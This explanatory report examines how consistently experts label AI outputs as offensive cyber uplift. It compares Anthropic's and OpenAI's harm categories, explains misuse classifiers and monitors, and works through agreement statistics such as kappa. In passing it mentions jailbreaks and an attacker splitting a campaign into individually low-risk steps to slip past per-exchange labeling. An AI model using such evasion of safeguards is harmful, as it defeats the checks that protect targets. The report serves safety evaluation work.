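# How reliably experts agree when labeling AI outputs as offensive cyber uplift

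## What experts label and how the labels are used

Offensive cyber uplift is how far an AI output takes an attacker beyond what they could do with the tools and information they already have. Large language models can now find flaws in software and turn some of them into working attacks. Defenders want the same skills because they must find a flaw before they can fix it, so security specialists call most of this work dual use. A company that releases a capable model has to decide which requests the model should serve and whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Both decisions rely partly on raters, which are people or sometimes other models that label requests or outputs independently of one another. If two competent raters would label the same output differently, the decision depends partly on who read it.

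### Harm, uplift and difficulty

Raters asked whether an output is dangerous can interpret the question in at least three ways. A rater who assigns a harm label decides whether the output falls in a harmful or prohibited category. Ransomware does, even if it is clumsy and better ransomware is for sale. A rater who judges uplift has to compare the output with the scanners, public exploit collections and other models that the attacker could have used instead. A rater who judges difficulty estimates how skilled a human would have to be to do the same task, regardless of what tools exist or what the rules prohibit.

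Anthropic gives an example that separates these judgments in its July 2026 account of the cyber safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone using a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, to make a model find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior from a model would give the attacker no uplift, even though the activity is of the same kind and a human working from scratch would still need the same skill.

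In capture-the-flag challenges, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company's in-house cybersecurity expert sorted public challenges by whether they required high school, collegiate or professional knowledge. These labels rate difficulty but don't measure how much a solution would help an attacker, who may be able to look the answer up.

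Uplift also depends on the attacker's expertise. In a draft scale for jailbreak severity, Anthropic gives the highest score for capability gain to outputs that match a domain expert's work or significantly speed experts up. It gives a lower score to a technique that produces many candidate outputs when only some are effective, because the attacker must then supply the expert judgment the model was supposed to replace. An output that looks like expert work can therefore do little for a novice who cannot tell whether it is sound.

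### Two sets of categories

Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four categories for Fable 5. Prohibited use covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power system through its digital controls. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, in which a client authorizes someone to try to break in, and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this work every day, but it has a high potential for harm. Low-risk dual use is mostly defensive and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analyzing logs.

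OpenAI published three main categories with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Low-risk dual use means legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an attack if misused. A classroom exercise on a known weakness would fit. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and high-scale scanning, as long as nobody steals data, deploys malware or does other damage. The third category, harmful actions, covers working malware, data theft and destructive acts on other people's systems.

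The names overlap more than the contents do.

| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ransomware or other working malware | Prohibited | Harmful action |
| Stealing credentials | High-risk dual use | Harmful action |
| Evading detection tools | Prohibited | Available to vetted users for security testing |
| Scanning systems | Low-risk dual use if the systems are publicly accessible | High-risk dual use at large scale |
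| Reverse engineering malware | Benign | Available to vetted users |
| Everyday debugging | Benign | Outside the three categories |

Anthropic and OpenAI classify credential theft differently because they define their top categories differently. Anthropic reserves its prohibited category for activities that benefit attackers far more than defenders, and stealing or guessing passwords is a routine part of an authorized test. OpenAI's top category covers entering or damaging someone's systems without permission. Anthropic prohibits detection evasion because of its potential for harm and its frequency in real attacks, though it concedes that defenders use it regularly. OpenAI lists detection evasion, along with malware reverse engineering, among the uses that its Trusted Access for Cyber program supports. That program gives vetted users high-risk dual-use capabilities, so OpenAI presumably counts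 at least some of this work as high-risk. Two raters, one trained on each company's scheme, could therefore agree on every fact about an output and still label it differently.

OpenAI's high-risk category also depends on words of degree. A rater has to decide whether exploitation is "complex" or a target is "hardened", so assigning the harm label involves something close to judging difficulty.

Anthropic's high-risk category includes "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means discovering flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find is low-risk. To apply this rule, a rater has to know or guess what rival models could do with the same code on the day of labeling. A correct label can become outdated when a competitor releases a better model, even though the output hasn't changed. Anthropic's reason for the rule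 is that once many models can find a flaw, letting Fable find and fix it helps defenders. But the company also describes its target as very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top security experts can identify. That description is based on difficulty for humans, so it may not cover the same flaws. For example, several models might easily find a flaw that only a top expert could find by hand.

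A request and the model's answer to it can also deserve different labels, so it matters which one the rater reads. OpenAI, explaining the safety training of its GPT-5 models, says that a high-level answer to a dual-use request can be safe, while a detailed and actionable answer to the same request may give a malicious user uplift. It therefore trains the models on the safety of the output instead of a yes-or-no reading of the user's intent.

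A single exchange may also be too small a unit to judge. OpenAI concluded from its threat modeling that the most serious cyber risks are best assessed as operations or campaigns. One under-studied danger it lists is that an attacker could split a campaign into steps that each count as low-risk. Experts could then label each step correctly even though the steps together amount to an attack.

### One output, two uses

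If a model reads the source code of a widely used server program, reports an unpublished flaw, and writes a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, a rater would probably label the output high-risk dual use under either scheme. Anthropic lists exploit development in that category, and OpenAI lists complex exploitation and "agentic" vulnerability research, in which the model works through many steps using its own tools.

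Labels on outputs from customer sessions inform a misuse classifier, an automated system that detects harmful requests or outputs and blocks, reroutes or reports them. People cannot read all of a large company's traffic, so experts help write the rules and label a sample, and the classifier applies their judgments to the rest. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic updated its classifier in a neighboring field. The company revised its written rules on harmful and allowed content and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then developed new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content while letting more benign work through.

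OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex works in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90 percent of such content. A reasoning model then reads the cyber conversations and assigns each response to a part of the taxonomy. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples that cybersecurity experts had labeled by hand, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. The monitor flagged 88.8 percent of the responses that the experts had placed in the high-risk or harmful categories, but only 24.1 percent of all the responses it flagged were in those categories.

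Both percentages use the experts' labels as reference labels, meaning they are treated as correct. If the experts had labeled the borderline cases the other way, both percentages would have changed even with the same monitor. The monitor's decision can lead to a block, an answer from a less capable model, or a mark against the customer's account.

The same output can also appear in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. The developer wants to know whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, finds two thresholds common among its members. A model reaches one by significantly helping people with little expertise conduct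 sophisticated attacks, and the other by carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. Amazon's policy refers to "material uplift" beyond public research and tools, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift is, so developers have to use their judgment.

Most of the tests measure uplift only indirectly. A controlled trial measures it more directly, because it compares people who work with the AI against people who work with search engines or other existing tools. In capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges (which emulate a whole network), a computer can often check whether the model succeeded, but someone still has to infer from the score what the model would add for an attacker. Experts therefore make judgments both when they choose and grade the tasks and when they interpret the results.

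Experts' interpretation can change how significant a successful attack appears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company had its Astra model attack a widely used, hardened browser while experts supervised only for safety and validation. Astra had a working chain of exploits after 29 hours. The experts then determined that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the production version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A check that only confirmed that the attack code ran would have scored the two attacks the same.

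The two uses treat a refusal in opposite ways. If the model declines to write the exploit for a customer, the safeguard has worked. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes at the task, so that they do not hide what the model can do. Labels made for one use also transfer poorly to the other. "High-risk dual use" may be a sufficient label for a classifier to handle our server exploit, but a threshold decision also depends on whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

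### Changes since mid-2026

Anthropic said in July that it might add items to its prohibited category or remove them. The July post has no revision notice, but the classifiers' behavior has changed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and sends blocked cyber requests to another model, Opus 4.8. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it describes the safeguards as equally robust. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier, a smaller safety margin or a redrawn category, and the number of blocks doesn't show which.

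OpenAI had already changed its policy by February, when it noted that the labels from its safeguard testing were based on an earlier version. In September it reported a further update with GPT-6 Astra, to better account for models that act as agents. The monitor still sorts responses by a threat taxonomy and blocks the high-risk ones, but OpenAI's examples have changed. In February it listed chained exploitation of third-party systems, in which an attacker combines several flaws, among harmful actions. In September it listed chained exploit development as dual-use assistance that it restricts for users outside its trusted access program. This may not be a reclassification, since writing a chain of exploits is different from running it against someone. Still, a rater using the February text could reasonably choose a more severe label than a rater using the September text.

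The link between label and action has changed more clearly. One account can now be refused help that another gets in full, even though a rater would give both outputs the same label. At launch, the general version of Astra would review code for security and write patches but refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of proof-of-concept tasks under the standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, which rules out most of the dual-use work its standard policy allows. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by offering Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, to organizations that pass its verification.

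## How agreement between raters is calculated

To find out how much its labels depend on who assigns them, a company can have two experts label the same outputs without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they sort 1,000 outputs into harmful and harmless, with these results:

| | Expert B: harmful | Expert B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: harmful | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Expert A: harmless | 30 | 900 | 930 |
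| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same label. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94 percent. Percent agreement can be high even when one rater ignores the content. A third expert who labeled every output harmless without reading any would agree with either of the first two on 93 percent of them. Bland makes the same point in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* with invented observers. One who always answers "no" agrees with a colleague 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as another observer whose answers are related to the colleague's.

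### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take out the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, we assume that each expert assigns the two labels at random but at the same rates as before, "harmful" for 7 percent of outputs and "harmless" for 93 percent. They would both say "harmful" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 and both say "harmless" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so chance agreement is the sum, about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which means the experts' agreement is a little over half of the way from chance to perfect. The expert who read nothing has a kappa of 0 with either of them. Kappa is negative if two raters agree less often than chance would predict.

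Even with 1,000 outputs, the estimate of kappa is fairly rough because so few outputs are in the harmful category. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected the earlier formulas for kappa's sampling error. The corrected formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.64 for these two experts.

### The prevalence paradox

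Now suppose the experts label a different set of 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful. They agree that 470 are harmful and 470 are harmless, and each labels 30 harmful that the other labels harmless. They still agree on 94 percent of outputs, but chance agreement is now only 0.50, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. When one category is rare, two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, because chance agreement is already close to 1 and a few disagreements remove much of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* shows the effect in real ratings, comparing two tables in each of which two rheumatologists agreed on 38 of 46 cases. Kappa was 0.63 where they saw the disease progressing in 37 percent of cases, and lower where they saw it in 80 percent. Young and Moody (2026), in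 *Code as a Weapon*, found kappas near zero in four imbalanced collections of malicious-code prompts on which their raters agreed 85 to 99 percent of the time.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can, oddly, go up when one rater is systematically stricter than the other. In one of Bland's examples, two observers agree on 80 of 100 cases, split their 20 disagreements evenly, and have a kappa of 0.37. If all 20 disagreements ran the same way, kappa would be 0.41, although one observer would say "yes" three times as often as the other. It's therefore worth reporting how often each rater used each label.

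The experts agreed less often on which outputs were harmful in the first set of 1,000 outputs than in the balanced set, so the paradox does not by itself show that kappa is broken for rare categories. In the first set, the two experts used the label "harmful" 140 times in total, and 80 of those labels fell on outputs that both had marked. Agreement on the harmful class is therefore 80 / 140, or 57 percent, which is the chance that if one expert calls an output harmful, the other does too. Agreement on the harmless class is 97 percent. In the balanced set, both figures are 94 percent.

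A misuse classifier learns what harm looks like mainly from the outputs that experts label harmful, and in the first set 43 percent of those labels are in dispute. The overall agreement of 94 percent obscures this problem, and the kappa of 0.54 suggests it without showing which class is affected. Reports should therefore give agreement on the harmful class next to any overall statistic, ideally with the four counts from the table, from which a reader can calculate the other figures.

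### Statistics for other kinds of labels

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who label the same items with unordered categories. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many extensions of this statistic.

**Weighted kappa** is used when some disagreements are worse than others, as with ordered categories. On Anthropic's four-category scheme, a split between prohibited and benign is more serious than one between the two dual-use categories. The analyst gives each possible pair of labels a weight between 0 (complete disagreement) and 1 (full agreement), then applies the kappa formula to the weighted totals. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on how many points the scale has.

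The weights can change the result a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyzed how two neurologists graded 149 patients in Winnipeg as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for only 43 percent of patients, which gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21. Kappa rises to 0.60 if neighboring grades count as full agreement. An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the labels can therefore choose them to get a higher or lower kappa.

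Merging categories has a similar effect. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a health visitor and a general practitioner who rated patients' health on a four-point scale. Their kappa rose from 0.13 to 0.19 when the analyst combined "poor" with "fair", and to 0.31 when the analyst also combined "good" with "excellent". A kappa for "block or allow" is therefore not comparable with one for a four-way taxonomy, even if the same experts did the labeling. In *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2014) recommends a separate coefficient for each category, rather than a single overall number, when there are three or more categories.

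**Fleiss' kappa** measures agreement among three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If three of five experts call an output harmful and two call it harmless, four of the ten pairs agree (three on harmful and one on harmless), so agreement on that output is 40 percent. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each label is used across all raters, so the same people don't have to label every item. Bland reports a study in which ten psychotherapy analysts classified 40 statements by the role the speaker was taking. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, and the probability of getting a value that high by chance was less than one in a thousand. That result rules out random labeling, but experts should be expected to do better than chance.

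**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores. It therefore suits large labeling projects in which each expert sees only some of the outputs. Like kappa, it is subject to the prevalence paradox, and both are 0.54 for the table of 1,000 outputs.

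**The intraclass correlation** is for numerical scores, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters and random error. Some versions measure consistency and others measure absolute agreement. If one expert always scores two points above another, a consistency version treats the pair as perfectly reliable because the gap is constant, while an absolute agreement version counts the gap as disagreement. If the company acts on every score above 7, it needs an absolute agreement version, since the two experts would score different outputs above 7.

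**Gwet's AC1** was designed to solve the prevalence paradox. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every label as a possible guess. With two categories, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. In the table of 1,000 outputs, p is 0.07, so chance agreement falls from 0.87 to 0.13 and AC1 is 0.93. On the balanced set, AC1 and kappa are both 0.88.

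Gwet tested AC1 on simulated raters who guessed on 5 percent of items, in a population where 95 percent of cases were positive. Kappa was 32 to 39 percent too low on average, and AC1 was less than 1 percent too low. But the simulated raters were always right when they weren't guessing, which is a doubtful assumption for cyber labels because two experts can disagree with full confidence if they read a rule differently.

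AC1 can also be high when it shouldn't be. The expert who called all 1,000 outputs harmless without reading them has an AC1 of 0.92 with either colleague. In Gwet's own example of the paradox, two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases, or 94 percent, yet kappa is slightly below zero. They used the rarer label seven times between them, never on the same case. Gwet considers such a kappa very hard to justify, but it fairly describes their agreement if the rarer label is the one that matters. AC1 is useful as a second measure when one category dominates, but it is a poor substitute for reporting agreement on the harmful class.

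### Cut-offs

Researchers usually describe kappa values with Landis and Koch's scale. Negative values are "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's standard for alpha is stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667.

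Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent names for the values in their multiple sclerosis example, and did not derive the boundaries from theory or data. Other authors have set different boundaries. KUB Datalab's *Cohens Kappa* reproduces two scales. A kappa of 0.54 is "fair to good" on one and "weak" on the other. Under Krippendorff's rule, an alpha of 0.54 would disqualify the data.

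A more serious problem than where the cutoffs fall is that the label partly reflects the mix of outputs. The two experts who agreed on 94 percent of outputs have "moderate" agreement on one set and "almost perfect" agreement on the other. A general scale also can't account for the consequences of an error. Bland says that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for, and Krippendorff likewise based the required level on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. A kappa of 0.54 may be adequate for a rough count of how much traffic concerns exploits, but it would be worrying if a single expert's label could get someone's account suspended.

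### Raters with a sensitivity and a specificity

The paradox is easier to understand if we treat a rater like a medical test. The rater's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs they mark as harmful, and their specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs they mark as harmless. These definitions assume that every output has a correct label, which is debatable for some dual-use outputs.

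Suppose two raters, each with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, label 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are truly harmful. Each rater catches 80 of the harmful outputs and wrongly marks 45 of the 900 harmless ones, for a total of 125. If their errors are independent, they will both mark the same 64 harmful outputs and about 2 of the same harmless ones. They agree on 88 percent of all outputs, but chance agreement is 78 percent, so kappa is only about 0.46.

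For two equally accurate, independent raters the general formula is:

kappa = P(1 − P)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [M(1 − M)]

P is the prevalence, and M is the share of outputs each rater marks as harmful. The next table shows the formula's results for the same two raters with different mixes of outputs.

| Prevalence of harmful outputs | Percent agreement | Kappa | Agreement on the harmful class |
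|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 39% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 76% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. As harmful outputs become rarer, percent agreement rises, but kappa and agreement on the harmful class fall sharply because false alarms make up a growing share of the outputs each rater marks as harmful. At 1 percent prevalence, each rater marks about 50 harmless outputs for every 8 harmful ones. No mix of outputs would raise this pair's kappa above about 0.60, so they could never meet Krippendorff's lower limit. Uebersax (1987) warned in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* that researchers who rely on the conventional labels could reject a useful procedure for this reason.

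As the table also shows, kappa depends on how the company picked the outputs. Test sets usually contain far more harmful material than real traffic does, because experts labeling a random sample would mostly read ordinary debugging. These two raters would have a kappa of 0.58 on a test set that was half harmful and 0.10 on traffic that was 1 percent harmful. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, by Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, lists nonrandom sampling among the frequent mistakes in this kind of research. A set of deliberately difficult cases, like the one OpenAI used to test its monitor, probably lowers agreement instead, because experts are more likely to disagree about borderline outputs.

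The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the model. In Uebersax's example, if raters catch each positive case with a probability of 0.7, two of them will both catch 49 percent of such cases. But if half the cases are easy (0.9) and half are hard (0.5), the average is still 0.7 and both raters catch 53 percent. Working ransomware is easier to label than a half-finished scanning script, so real experts should agree somewhat more often than the model predicts. Uebersax suggests having many raters judge the same cases. With ten experts per output, researchers can see whether the disagreements cluster on a few borderline outputs or occur everywhere.

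### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how consistently raters label the same items, and validity is whether the labels are correct. Every statistic in this section measures reliability, but disagreement also limits validity. If each output has one correct label, one expert was wrong on each of the 60 outputs on which the two disagreed, so their average accuracy cannot be above 97 percent. Their agreement on the other 940 outputs does not show that they were accurate, because both could be wrong about any of them.

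Uebersax calculated that two raters who each correctly label 80 percent of positive cases and 80 percent of negative ones have a kappa of 0.36 when half the cases are positive. Uebersax also found that two raters who are each right only 20 percent of the time have the same kappa, because they are often wrong about the same cases.

Two pairs of good raters can have the same kappa even though they make different errors. At 10 percent prevalence, kappa is 0.46 for two raters who each have 92 percent sensitivity and specificity, and also for two who each have 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. Out of 1,000 outputs, a rater from the first pair misses 8 harmful ones and wrongly marks 72 harmless ones, while a rater from the second misses 20 and wrongly marks 45. A company worried about missed attacks would much prefer the first pair, and one worried about blocking defenders would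 prefer the second.

*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that kappa can indicate validity under certain circumstances. If raters make independent errors and the prevalence is known, a high kappa is hard to reach unless the raters are accurate or reliably wrong. But experts who share a background or a rulebook may not make independent errors. Under Anthropic's rule for "high-uplift" flaws, for example, two experts with the same outdated idea of what rival models can find may agree on a label and both be wrong. Training raters together can spread a mistaken reading of the rules as easily as a correct one, and either can raise agreement.

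The direct way to check labels is to compare them with something more authoritative. For some cybersecurity questions, an evaluator can run the exploit, or give the same code to a rival model and see whether it finds the flaw. There is no such test for whether an activity helps attackers far more than defenders. Psychiatry has the same problem, and Uebersax suggested comparing routine diagnoses with those of an expert panel that has much more information about each case. The panel could be wrong too, but the comparison would allow separate estimates of how often the routine raters miss a case and how often they raise a false alarm.

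## Reported agreement on cyber labels

No published study seems to report a kappa for security experts independently rating AI outputs for offensive uplift. AI companies and evaluators may have such figures in their own records or reports. For now, anyone estimating how often two experts would agree has to rely on studies that used other items or asked other questions.

### Malicious-code benchmarks

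In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of requests for malicious code, which appeared between July 2023 and October 2025. None of them reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement for its labels of whether a model refused, even though someone has to decide whether each response was harmful.

As substitutes, some collections use labels their authors assigned. Others rely on automated classifiers, where the code came from, or what it does. RedCode, for example, runs an agent's code in an isolated environment and checks the effect, which shows whether the code works but not whether it provides uplift.

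In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody say that the checks on labels in this literature range from one author's manual review to nothing documented. This slightly understates the checks in MalwareBench, since Young and Moody themselves report that three annotators from the field labeled 300 of its responses. The annotators graded each response on four levels, from irrelevant to fully realized malicious code, so they came closer to judging usefulness than a rater who only records refusals. GPT-4o's grades matched the manual labels about 80 percent of the time, or 90 percent if the four levels are merged into two. But MalwareBench doesn't report how often the three annotators agreed. Without that figure, it's unclear whether GPT-4o was wrong on the other 20 percent or whether another expert would have differed just as often.

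*RMCBench* (2024) used GPT-4 to label 5,203 responses as good (the model refused), bad (it gave harmful help) or unclear, and two of the benchmark's authors checked a sample of 269. According to the paper's table of counts, GPT-4 and the authors chose the same label for 237 of these, or 88 percent, with a kappa of about 0.75. The paper reports a higher overall accuracy of 96.2 percent because it weights the accuracy for each label by how often GPT-4 used it, and GPT-4 rarely used "unclear", the label on which it did worst.

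The authors considered 38 responses unclear, and GPT-4 called 27 of those bad. Some contained fragments of malicious code that the authors found too incomplete to be meaningful. A rater judging harm could reasonably agree with GPT-4 about such a fragment, but a rater judging uplift should agree with the authors, since a meaningless fragment doesn't help an attacker. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the two authors.

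Researchers outside cybersecurity also check model judges against their own labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the researchers and their model judge agreed on whether a response was unsafe for 91 percent of 80 responses, and on whether the model had refused a harmless request for 79 percent of 104 responses. The researchers chose examples that were likely to be difficult. The paper converts these percentages to kappas of 0.82 and 0.58 by assuming that chance agreement was 50 percent. If one label was more common than the other in both sets of ratings, the true kappas are lower. These figures measure how well a model reproduces its developers' judgment, not whether outside experts would agree with the developers.

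Young and Moody's review covers only public collections, not the test sets that companies keep for their own classifiers. Sometimes a company has no agreement to report because it used a single rater, as OpenAI did when its in-house expert sorted hacking challenges by difficulty. Young and Moody report kappas for their own collection, but these measure agreement among language models that sorted requests for code from requests for knowledge. No human experts labeled the same requests for comparison.

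### Offensive contribution

The study whose labels come closest to measuring uplift gives no agreement statistic. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Security experts labeled requests on five dimensions, including how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied. The paper acknowledges that this judgment may be subjective but reports "only minor disagreement" among the experts. It doesn't give the number of experts or the number of requests they labeled, or define "minor".

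The experts had also helped to design the categories. They repeatedly looked for requests that had identical labels but seemed to deserve different treatment, and then revised the definitions. People who have argued over a definition together will probably apply it more consistently than a newcomer who only reads it. The labels may also not have been final, because several worked examples in the appendix use "primary execution" for this dimension, which isn't one of its four published categories.

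The experts agreed less on other questions. Linder and colleagues call the labels for how often legitimate users would make a request "highly subjective" because experts base their answers on their own workplaces. They suggest using collected data instead. The experts also disagreed about how much skill it takes to extract data from the file in which a Windows network stores its accounts. Some chose the category for one to three years of experience, and others chose three to ten. Linder and colleagues recommend combining labels from several annotators.

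Even a kappa from this project would not have been an exact measure of agreement on uplift. The experts rated requests assuming the model would comply fully and correctly, so they didn't have to judge the quality of real outputs. The framework also omits the gap between what a user can already do and what the model provides, though it lists this as a possible future addition.

### Web attack payloads

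The most detailed agreement figures for security experts come from Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They tested how well four models understand web attack payloads. A payload is the part of a request to a website that carries the attack, such as text that makes the site's database run an attacker's command. The main set has 240 items: 100 attacks from two public collections, 100 disguised versions, and 40 harmless requests.

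Three security annotators produced the reference labels. In one task, they scored out of 5 how well explanations described what a payload was meant to do, with accuracy weighted at 50 percent, completeness at 30 percent, and context at 20 percent. Context means whether the explanation considers where and under what conditions the attack would work. In another task, they rated the payload's severity from 1 (informational probing) to 5 (for example, running any command on the server).

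| Stage | Explanation, total score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, first blind round | Weighted kappa 0.22–0.41 | Weighted kappa 0.71–0.80 |
| Relabeling with fixed descriptions of each score | Weighted kappa 0.53–0.65 | Not reported |
| After discussion and adjudication | Weighted kappa 0.93–0.97 | Not reported |
| Fourth expert, 200 items from the main set | Intraclass correlation 0.85 | Weighted kappa 0.82 |
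| Fourth expert, separate validation set | Intraclass correlation 0.59 | Weighted kappa 0.86 |

The annotators reached kappas of 0.93 to 0.97 after receiving feedback, discussing their differences, and settling disputed scores through adjudication. High agreement was almost guaranteed by then, so these values don't show that experts can score explanations reliably, and Sun and colleagues present them only as a description of convergence. The relabeling round is better evidence of what calibration can do. With more precise written descriptions of the scores, kappa rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.53–0.65, although some of the gain may come from scoring the same payloads a second time.

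The low figures in the first round come mainly from the accuracy and completeness scores. The annotators agreed well on context, with unweighted kappas of 0.71 to 0.80, but kappa was only 0.14 to 0.24 for accuracy and about zero to 0.29 for completeness. Sun and colleagues attribute the initial disagreement to differences in the annotators' criteria and in how they used the scale. Better instructions can reduce both problems.

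Sun and colleagues base their main claim of reliability on the fourth expert. On the main set, 92.5 percent of this expert's total scores were within half a point of the agreed ones. But they call this exercise "re-verification" and describe only the first round as double-blind, without saying whether the fourth expert could see the existing scores. If the expert could see them, the correlation of 0.85 is probably too high, because people who check a score tend to stay close to it.

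Agreement on explanations was lower in the validation set, which Sun and colleagues built mostly from firewall alerts and requests recorded on real systems. The fourth expert checked 60 of its 180 records. The correlation fell to 0.59, and the average difference between scores rose from 0.18 to 0.33 points. Sun and colleagues treat 0.75 as the conventional minimum for this statistic and report the 0.59 only in an appendix. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that experts may agree less on the messier material in a company's traffic than on a carefully prepared set.

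Experts can disagree even about technical descriptions if the rule is vague. Two experts independently decided whether each validation payload was disguised, and their kappas for the two batches were 0.40 and 0.61. After the team refined the criteria and settled the disputes, kappa was 1. Under the final rules, routine encoding of web requests doesn't count as a disguise, which was presumably one of the points the experts had disagreed on.

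Severity ratings were much more consistent from the start. Each level is tied to a concrete consequence, and the annotators rated what a payload could do in principle rather than what it would do to a particular organization. The set also ranges from harmless requests to attacks that take over a server, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

A smaller check in the same study comes closest to expert labeling of AI outputs. Two experts scored 192 written explanations, 48 from each of the four models.

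| Part of the score | Same score from both experts | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 189 of 192 | 0.80 |
| Completeness | 100 of 192 | 0.24 |
| Context | 158 of 192 | 0.41 |

On every part, the experts were within one point of each other for 191 of the 192 explanations. Their average total score was 4.8 out of 5, so the low kappas partly reflect how little the explanations differed. The kappa for accuracy could also change easily, because it is based on only three disagreements. Still, the experts gave different scores for completeness almost half the time. Completeness includes whether the explanation covers the steps needed to exploit the flaw, and an attacker would have to work out any missing steps alone. If a policy treated only fully complete explanations as dangerous, a one-point difference in completeness could change the label.

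The experts in this study scored how well an explanation described an attack, or how much damage the attack could do. None of them judged uplift. The 100 original attacks are all public, so a model that reproduced one would provide little uplift, even if the attack was rated as severe.

### Safety and practicality

*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports agreement on questions closer to uplift, though not specific to cybersecurity. Three human experts rated 100 model responses for safety and for practicality (how readily someone could apply them). With each scale reduced to two categories, pairs of experts agreed on average on 82 percent of responses for safety and 77 percent for practicality. For three raters and two categories, these averages imply that all three agreed on 73 responses for safety and 66 for practicality.

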